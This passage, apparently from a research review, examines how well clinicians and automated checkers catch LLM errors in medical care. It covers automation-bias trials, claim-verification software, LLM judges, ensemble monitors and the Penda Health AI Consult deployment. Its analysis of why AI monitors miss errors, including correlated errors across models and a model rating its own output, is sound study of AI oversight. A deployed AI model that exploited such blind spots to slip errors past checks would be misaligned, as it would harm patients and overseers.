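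These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the gap among those who consulted it would be about 40 points on a faulty case. Neither assumption is certain, but the 14-point average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who reads it.

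However, automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The trial assigned no group to work without AI, so it compared physicians offered partly wrong advice with physicians offered correct advice. Correct advice may have raised the control group's performance above what physicians would achieve alone. A physician who recognised and ignored a wrong recommendation would still have missed that help. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not prevent automation bias, but it cannot show whether training reduced it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later tested warning cues as a remedy.

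Researchers had found similar effects before generative tools arrived. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI system. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%, so expertise protected them only partly. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or otherwise limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

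### Errors that nobody planted

Some simulations use mistakes that an AI system makes on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used this approach to estimate how many of the AI's errors doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with software that played the patient. A diagnostic assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the doctors saw them only in consultations randomly assigned to AI support.

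When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. On these estimates, about 70% of the apparent deference to the AI would have occurred even if the doctor had not seen the suggestion, because doctors and the software tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The 17-percentage-point difference may reflect automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

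This affects how to interpret a missed error, but the check protects the patient no better when the doctor makes the AI's mistake independently than when she copies it. Shared mistakes are another example of overlapping blind spots, this time between the AI and the person who checks it.

Overall, doctors still did better with the assistant. They included the right diagnosis among their three choices in 74.6% of consultations with AI support, compared with 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favoured the AI because the unassisted doctors could not consult any reference material. One of the three authors worked for the company that makes the assistant.

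O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of a net benefit in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. They tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists, from a pool of nine at Stanford, assessed each patient. One of the two, chosen at random, worked with AMIE, which supplied a full written assessment and answered questions. Heart specialists then judged both cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AI.

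The specialists found clinically significant errors in 14 of the 107 assisted assessments (13.1%) and 26 of the 107 unassisted ones (24.3%). Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. But the cardiologists reported that AMIE produced a clinically significant hallucination, meaning content that the records did not support, in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the scan report, and withdrew it when the cardiologist questioned it.

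O'Sullivan and colleagues describe it as reassuring that cardiologists identified most hallucinations. The trial's evidence for this is weaker than its evidence for the overall benefit, because the 6.5% includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists themselves noticed. The specialists graded the cardiologists' finished assessments, not AMIE's original text, so there is no count of unnoticed hallucinations and the share caught is unknown. But if an unnoticed hallucination led to a serious error in the finished assessment, the specialists could have counted that error, and the assisted group did better even with any such errors included.

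This result is compatible with the harm that Qazi and colleagues found. Suppose that correct advice raises a physician's accuracy by *g* percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by *h*, in both cases compared with working alone. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the net effect is

(1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *h*.

Suppose *g* is 10 and *h* is 30. When half of the advice is wrong, physicians lose 10 points on average. When 5% is wrong, they gain 8 points, although each wrong recommendation does as much damage as before. They break even when 25% is wrong. An average gain is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works, and an organisation has to measure *h*, or the catch rate, separately.

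People can also make the opposite mistake of not using correct advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. However the physicians used its answers, their scores showed little of the model's advantage. A simulation that counts only missed errors would not detect this loss.

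*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some evidence against physicians in live care routinely pasting a chatbot's conclusions into their notes. It reports a randomised trial of a chatbot for patients on their way to a specialist. An automated classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from the notes of other physicians. But the analysis tested for a systematic difference across all notes, so it could easily miss a physician who accepted an occasional wrong statement.

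### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Planted errors made up 4 of the 18 drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' and half of the recommendations for one group in Qazi and colleagues'. Whether these rates are realistic depends on what counts as an error. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues, in which 2 of 100 AI-written clinical summaries contained hallucinations but 25 left out relevant information. *One note in three* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study, verified at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial note-drafting products. A batch with about a fifth of its drafts faulty, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, is therefore plausible if every omission counts, but it contains far more invented facts or dangerous advice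 than a doctor would normally meet.

Psychologists have studied whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Early research on vigilance used brief signals that a person could miss by looking away. Checking a draft reply is more like a visual search, because the draft stays on the screen until the doctor sends it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for medical scans. People also miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

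Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, studied the question in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with known answers, half of them showing cancer, to the routine work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory.

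The last column of the table shows how many targets people would miss in 1,000 images at each frequency.

| Setting | Images with a target | Targets missed | Missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search (Wolfe and colleagues) | 50% | 7% | 35 |
| Laboratory search (Wolfe and colleagues) | 10% | 16% | 16 |
| Laboratory search (Wolfe and colleagues) | 1% | 30% | 3 |
| Mammograms, laboratory (Evans and colleagues) | 50% | 12% | 60 |
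| Mammograms, clinic (Evans and colleagues) | about 1% | 30% | 3 |

As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them but a smaller number in total. If the same holds for AI drafts, a more accurate model would lead to fewer wrong replies, even though doctors would catch a smaller share of its errors.

Poor visibility does not explain most of the misses in the clinic. Radiologists missed 15 cancers there, and all six readers found seven of those in the laboratory. False alarms were also slightly less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), although the difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues interpret this pattern as a change of threshold, with radiologists wanting stronger evidence before they call an image abnormal when cancer is rare. Similarly, a doctor who has approved 50 good drafts in a row might be more willing to accept an odd sentence in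 the next one.

An experiment with a mock AI model gives more direct support. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for target letters while boxes, supposedly drawn by the model, marked possible targets. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall but more often accepted a box that contained the wrong letter. The researchers concluded that participants had stopped looking carefully inside the boxes after seeing many correct ones.

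*For the record*, a review of tools that turn clinical speech into notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with older speech-recognition technology from 63.6% to 7.8%. The frequency of errors might help explain this result too, since reviewers who keep finding errors have good reason to stay alert. Misheard words may also be easier to notice than a fluent false statement from an LLM, so the result is a poor guide to how well people check generated drafts.

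This evidence suggests that simulations with frequent errors overstate how often people would catch errors in routine work. But no experiment described here varied only the frequency of errors in LLM drafts. The evidence from images makes an overstatement likely, but doesn't show how large it would be for patient messages.

### Other differences from real work

Several features of a simulation could instead make people look worse at catching errors than they are. Some participants may make less effort because their mistakes can't harm a patient. They also don't know the patients. A doctor who prescribed the warfarin herself might remember it when she sees the question about ibuprofen, whereas a participant has only the information the researchers provide.

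Experiments may also make people work with drafts they would otherwise discard. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts the system offered. Choosing which drafts to use may filter out some errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to compare drafts that clinicians had and had not used. It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per unused draft.

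This filter worked less well for subtle errors. Faults in clinical reasoning made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts that clinicians used. For example, a draft might not tell a patient to seek urgent care or explain which symptoms should prompt a return visit. A simulation that requires participants to edit every draft will therefore overstate how many errors reach patients, though it may do so less for the most important omissions.

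Other features make participants more careful than they would be at work. Physicians who volunteer for a study of AI drafts may suspect that some of the drafts are wrong and read them more closely. They may also have better working conditions. Cusacovich and colleagues asked their doctors to work from home with a headset, in a quiet place and without interruptions, but most people don't answer patient messages in those conditions. Both differences would make a simulation understate how often people miss errors at work.

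The mammogram experiment gives some idea of how these influences combine, because the two readings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. They missed fewer than half as many cancers there as in routine work, when they should have missed more if the lack of consequences had been the main influence. Evans and colleagues could not separate the effect of frequency from that of the setting, but in this case the artificial test clearly made the readers look better than they were in practice. Hiding test cases in routine work avoids this problem but makes the study more complicated.

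Qazi and colleagues and Cusacovich and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o, and AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so results that depend on the quality of the AI, such as AMIE's 6.5% hallucination rate, are out of date. A catch rate for seeded errors stays relevant for longer because it measures how well readers spot errors, provided that current models still make the same kinds of mistake. They may now rarely misspell a medicine, for example. If progress mainly removes such obvious errors, doctors will have fewer to find, but the remaining ones will be harder to notice, and even a catch rate of one third could be too optimistic.

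## Which changes to the checking step reduce missed errors?

In Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, physicians still followed wrong advice after twenty hours of training. Besides training, organisations can change what the reader sees, or have software check the output before anyone reads it. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on staged cases.

### A warning beside the advice

In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning display on 72 physicians, all trained in using LLMs. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while a second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each case. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence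 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating set the colour of the light. Under the rules Qazi and colleagues registered before the trial, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

The two cues always appeared together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The accuracy figure alone may have made physicians read more carefully by reminding them that ChatGPT makes mistakes. In that case, a hospital could leave out the traffic light and save the cost of running three more models. Or the traffic light may have produced the whole benefit by pointing to the faulty cases. A trial would need four groups to separate these explanations: one with neither cue, one with only the accuracy figure, one with only the traffic light, and one with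 both.

Graders gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so the score also doesn't measure the share of errors physicians caught. If the cues made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, the gain in the three with faulty advice was about 15 points. But the cues may also have made some physicians doubt good advice, and an average over all six cases wouldn't show that.

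If the rating models give high confidence to a bad recommendation, the light turns orange or even green and wrongly reassures the physician. Averaging can also mask a low rating from the one model that detects a problem. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85% and two models each give a wrong recommendation a confidence of 95%. The light then turns red only if the third model's rating is below 65%. Conversely, a red light on sound advice could lead a physician to discard a correct diagnosis.

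One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, also gave the advice. This probably mattered less in the trial than it would in practice, because the researchers had planted the errors. In live use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to approve that diagnosis.

### Showing the model's reasoning

An explanation might show a physician where the advice went wrong, which a red light doesn't do. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and left GPT-4's own mistakes in the output.

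| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% CI) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses, briefly justified | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

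The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice errors. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but radiologists who saw the reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong answer about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. Some of the reasoning group's advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but in the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning and 96% with the list. The 30% figure is also based on only four cases.

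Results were less encouraging in a study of rare blood diseases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians at one Chinese hospital diagnosed five cases each. They first answered alone, then saw ten diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT-o1, and finally read the model's reasoning. The suggestions improved scores, mainly among less experienced physicians, but the reasoning led to no significant further improvement.

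When the correct diagnosis was missing from the ten suggestions, physicians' answers were much less likely to improve, and reading the reasoning did not change this. The odds ratio for failing to improve was 46 before they read it and 54 afterwards. Both estimates are extremely imprecise, with confidence intervals of about 6 to 5,900 and 7 to 6,900. Yu and colleagues also counted an unchanged answer as a failure to improve, so the ratios don't separate physicians whom the list misled from those it didn't help. The study shows that reading the reasoning did not make up for a list without the correct diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence that such a list made physicians' answers worse.

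Timing may partly explain why the two studies differ. Yu's physicians committed to two answers before they saw any reasoning, while Spitzer's radiologists saw it from the start.

### Checking each claim against a source

Software can check an AI's statements against a reference document. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built such a checker and measured its error rate in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*.

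First, GPT-5.4 answers a cardiology question from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into single claims, such as the heart rate at which a diagnosis applies. A search then finds the five guideline passages closest to each claim, and GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrites any refuted claims, and the software checks the new answer the same way, up to three times.

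The researchers ran 160 questions through this process three times under each of four search settings. They audited all 606 claims that the checker refuted on its first pass. Only 284 (47%) were genuine errors. In another 235, the claim agreed with the guideline and the checker was mistaken. The rest were supported by a different source or a different version of the guideline. A physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the researchers used this review to estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

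At an error rate of 3.2%, the 14,274 claims the checker accepted contained about 452 errors. It caught 284 others, so its catch rate was roughly 39%, though the uncertainty in the 3.2% means the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 75%. The checker wrongly flagged only about 2% of sound claims, but there were so many of them that false alarms outnumbered the errors it caught.

Running the process more than once seemed to help. A single run flagged 36–41% of the errors that the audit confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71–80%. But the runs probably differed in their answers as well as their checks, so some of a run's apparent misses may be errors that its answer never contained.

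Automatic rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers. Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure includes only errors that the checker still flagged. The checker accepted an estimated 452 other errors on the first pass, about one for every four answers. Those that the physician found were small but potentially important. For example, two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

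False alarms also depend on how literally the software compares the text with its source. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a strict check of AI-written visit notes put the average hallucination rate at 35.2%. Allowing for synonyms and ordinary clinical inference lowered it to about 9–10%. The strict check had flagged "lisinopril" because the source used the drug's brand name, Zestril. Both versions flagged a note that recorded an allergy to sulfonamides when the patient had mentioned only penicillin.

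No amount of tuning helps if the source itself is incomplete, like a medication list that lacks the patient's warfarin.

### Comparing several models

When no reliable source is available, a second model can help check an answer. Asking one model the same question repeatedly reveals some errors, because invented answers often vary, but *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) points out that this fails when the model keeps producing the same false answer. A majority vote among different models may reject that answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a method that needs less computation. A second model processes the first one's answer, and software measures how unlikely the words are according to the second model. On tests of reasoning, factual recall and mathematics, this predicted errors better than the first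 model's own uncertainty did.

In the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, using the same guideline passages. GPT-5.4 disputed 11, and the physician found that three of those claims were wrong. The physician's sample suggests that six or seven of the other 289 were also wrong. By this estimate, which rests on only five confirmed errors, the second model caught about a third of the errors that the first had missed and wrongly disputed about 3% of sound claims.

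GPT-5.4 also agreed with nearly half of the first checker's 235 mistaken objections. Acting only on claims that both models refuted would have raised the share of justified flags from 47% to 61%, but would also have let through 18% of the errors that the first checker had caught.

Combining models did less well on real patient messages. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on 2,000 texts from US patients with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 described a hazard. The best balanced combination of tools caught 68.5% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the other messages. Another arrangement, which used disagreement between tools to organise clinicians' review, caught 93.9%. But it flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages, including about 87% of the harmless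 ones, so clinicians would still have had to read nearly all of them. The tools were detecting danger in patients' own messages, which is a different task from finding mistakes in an AI draft.

### Using one model to judge another

Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on clinical notes with a single fact removed and on complete versions of the same notes.

| How the judge worked | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
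|---|---|---|
| Asked once whether the note was accurate | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Asked once whether it was accurate and complete | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Scored accuracy and completeness eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Listed the facts in the transcript, then checked each in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Did the same within a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first three judges flagged flawed notes only slightly more often than complete ones. Asking about completeness made the judge flag more notes of both kinds without making it much better at telling them apart. The third design did better with wrong statements. On a separate set of texts that physicians had labelled, it caught 51.3% of the texts with an error and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

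An omission leaves no text for the judge to examine, which may be why "is anything missing?" is so hard to answer. The last two methods replace that question with a series of easier ones. In the warfarin case, the software would first list the patient's medicines and then check whether the reply accounted for each. But both methods missed most omissions and did poorly when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. The researchers set the flagging rules for these two methods after the main run, so their results may be somewhat better than they would be on new notes.

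Other studies fit this pattern. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* found that a jury of LLMs could closely reproduce physicians' judgements of whether a clinical summary contained key facts. By contrast, in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six models agreed poorly with radiology experts when looking for hallucinations in general, missing some and reporting others that did not exist.

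Adding a stage that tries to disprove each flagged error can reduce false alarms. In *One note in three*, two models from different families tried to refute 5,898 possible errors in AI-written notes, and 618 remained. A filter this strict may also discard some genuine errors.

### Ensemble monitoring in radiology

Researchers at Stanford have built a monitor that checks an AI tool's result while a radiologist is reading a scan (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*). Five smaller models check the same scan for a brain bleed, and the share that agree with the tool becomes a confidence score. If all five agree, the radiologist can proceed with more confidence; if few do, she can look again or ask a colleague. The monitor doesn't need access to the tool's inner workings, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

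The monitored tools are detection models that classify scans as showing a bleed or not, so counting agreement is easy. With generative models, two drafted replies can use different words to give the same advice, or nearly the same words to give opposite advice. A hospital would need a reliable way to compare the meaning of these replies before it could use this method on them.

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans. When the main tool reported a bleed, alerts about low confidence improved accuracy enough to justify the false alarms, however common bleeds were. When the tool reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the benefit. Suppose the tool clears 1,000 scans, 10 of which contain a bleed. If alerts appear on 80% of the missed bleeds and 10% of the scans without a bleed, radiologists get 8 useful alerts and 99 false ones.

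The monitor tended to make mistakes on scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds, so the human reader is likely to be a weaker backup in those cases.

### Why models miss the same errors

Developers train many LLMs on overlapping public text, so several models can learn the same outdated rule if most of that text reflects an old guideline. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists memorised rules of thumb, common misconceptions and a preference for answers in certain positions as other reasons models might agree on a wrong answer. In Ding's tests on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on most questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Some of these errors also appeared in Claude models, which come from a different company.

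*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models shared characteristics or were more accurate. An organisation that chooses the best available model to check another leading model may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

Taking a majority vote doesn't prevent errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting provides no way to tell which model is right.

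*Beyond Consensus* (2025) shows the same problem in LLM judges. All 14 that it tested missed the same 26% of the invalid outputs. If their errors had been independent, and each had caught only a quarter of the invalid outputs, only about 2% of them would have got past all 14.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong about an image, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because the paper also found 134 questions on which all the usable answers agreed with one another but not with the key. Overlap in errors also varies between subjects. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, Claude and Gemini tended to fail on different questions, although they made only 8 and 9 errors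 out of 233.

Using another company's model to check the output is therefore a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't guarantee an independent check. Giving the checker information the first model lacked, such as the current guideline or a pharmacy's dispensing record, is more likely to reveal a mistake that both models would otherwise make.

### From staged scores to live errors

The frequency of errors affects how often warnings are correct, as well as how readers perform. Half of the recommendations in the traffic-light trial were wrong. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones. At the trial's error rate, 89% of red lights would be justified. If only 2% of recommendations were wrong, just 14% of red lights would be justified, and physicians would see about six false warnings for every true one. They might learn to ignore the light, but the trial's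 session of about 75 minutes was too short to show this.

Test material can differ from real work in other ways. Basu and colleagues found that two thirds of the messages scripted by physicians described a hazard, compared with 8% of their patients' real texts. Only 20% of the scripted messages contained colloquial language, compared with 59% of the real ones. Fox and colleagues found that none of the flagging thresholds from their benchmark carried over to notes from commercial products, so a hospital would have to recalibrate such a judge on its own notes before relying on it.

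Here too, published recommendations go further than the evidence supports. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) reviewed 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies. Output verification and human oversight were among the remedies mentioned most often.

Automated checking could also change how carefully people read. Suppose doctors catch 60% of errors on their own, and a hospital adds software that removes 39% of errors before the doctors see the drafts. If the doctors still catch 60% of the remaining errors, the share of errors missed falls from 40% to about 24%. If they read less carefully because the software has already checked the draft, and catch only 35% of the remaining errors, the share missed stays at about 40%. The experiments with warnings and explanations did not follow physicians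 in routine work, so they cannot show whether this happens.

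## What happened to AI errors in live use across 16 clinics in Kenya?

Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used an LLM in routine care since February 2024. Researchers have studied its tool, AI Consult, in an audit of past records, a rollout to half of the clinicians and a randomised trial. In the audit and the trial, they recorded what clinicians did when the tool gave bad advice.

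Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, a non-doctor with a three-year diploma who can diagnose and prescribe independently. AI Consult sends the officer's notes, with identifying details removed, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays the model's comments. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. An alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sign of a possible defect, which a specialist confirmed.

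AI Consult is therefore a check on people's work, but GPT-4o also gives bad advice. Officers can accept, alter or ignore any comment, and Penda relies on them to notice and reject the bad ones. Evidence that the tool catches officers' mistakes doesn't show that they reliably reject its bad advice.

### From a button to a traffic light

In version 1, the tool ran only when the officer clicked a button. The officer could choose a long consultation, a short summary or a management plan and, from September 2024, could also ask for comments on their notes. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Officers often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, and some kept it for complex or ambiguous cases. This is a problem for the safeguard, because officers who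 ask for help mainly when they are unsure must rely on their own knowledge to judge whether the help is right.

Penda introduced version 2 in January 2025. It runs automatically each time the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still keep her plan.

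Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the timing of the check mattered. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the check earlier.

### The audit of version 1

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) audited visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had asked for the long consultation. Thirty Kenyan doctors reviewed a random sample of 1,469 visits, comparing the officer's first notes, GPT-4o's advice and the final record.

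The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). The officer appeared to adopt it fully in 25 of these, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. All or part of this advice therefore appeared to reach the final record in 67 of the 115 visits, an escape rate of 58% (95% confidence interval roughly 49% to 67%). If only full adoption counts, the rate is 22%. In one visit, an officer followed the advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

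Invented or inaccurate facts were less common, appearing in 50 visits. In one, GPT-4o read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the officer meant "fair general condition". The harmful advice more often involved an unsuitable medicine (54 visits) or left out a critical possible diagnosis (37). Reviewers rated all but 14 of the 1,469 responses as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses received that rating. A checker that scored only general agreement with guidelines would have missed most of the harmful responses.

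The 58% includes both errors that GPT-4o introduced and officers' errors that it failed to catch. When Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the 37 visits with major safety concerns again, they found that most involved omissions. For example, GPT-4o had endorsed a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes, so the officer had no prompt to reconsider it. This review covered only the major cases, so it doesn't show how many of the 67 escaped errors were omissions.

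Officers may not have recognised the bad advice in the other 42%, since they changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of all audited visits.

Officers also used the tool to reduce risks in their own plans, which the reviewers counted in 118 visits. In the abstract, Agweyu and colleagues describe these risks as "fully mitigated", but their table combines full and partial mitigation. The detailed results give 67 visits with full mitigation and 51 with partial. (It is a coincidence that harmful advice also reached the record in 67 visits.)

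The researchers conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%), but they measured the two rates differently. Beneficial advice counted only if the officer changed her plan enough to reduce a risk. Harmful advice counted if it was reflected in the final record, so an officer whose own mistake GPT-4o had endorsed could be counted without changing her notes. A reluctance to revise plans could produce much of this gap even if officers judged good and bad advice equally well.

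Because officers were free to ignore the tool, that reluctance protected patients from some of its errors but also left many of the officers' own errors in place. In 362 visits, officers kept a potentially harmful plan although GPT-4o had given helpful guidance. That is more than seven times the 48 visits in which they did not act on harmful advice.

Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found no resulting harm to patients. This is reassuring but limited evidence. Even if the records captured every injury, a true injury rate of about 4% could still produce none in 67 visits. The records might also miss a patient who got worse and went to a hospital outside the network.

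### Who decides what counts as harmful?

Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team had audited version 1 soon after launch, scoring 99 outputs and rating none as harmful. If 7.8% of version 1's outputs were harmful by the team's standard, a sample of 99 would contain none about one time in 3,000. The two audits may have covered different kinds of request, but the reviewers probably also applied different standards. The results are easier to reconcile if only major concerns count, because at the later audit's rate of 2.5%, a sample of 99 would contain none about one time in 12.

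Judgements also varied within the later audit. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a second reviewer checked only a tenth of the visits. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the major concerns were judgement calls rather than clear errors. The escape rate depends on the reviewers' judgements as well as on what officers did.

Officers rated 31% of version 1's responses, and Obong'o and colleagues found that 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. The ratings covered every type of request and officers chose which responses to rate, so the 0.5% that were thumbs-down can't be compared directly with the 7.8% in the audit. Still, a hospital that monitored only this feedback would have seen almost no sign of the harmful advice that the reviewers found.

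### The rollout of version 2

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

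In the main period, from March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%), in relative terms, than officers without it. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it. They also imply that the doctors found a meaningful treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it.

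Displaying the alerts alone did not produce this improvement. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, which could easily be due to chance. Penda then began coaching officers and sending each one their "left in red" rate, the share of their visits in which the last alert on at least one topic was still red. This rate fell to about 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among those whose alerts were hidden. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

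The coaching also gave officers a reason not to override the tool when it was wrong. An officer who rightly rejects a bad red alert raises her "left in red" rate, while one who follows it may lower hers. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so encouraging officers to heed them was reasonable. But the measure counts careless and correct refusals alike, and Korom and colleagues did not report how often officers followed harmful advice.

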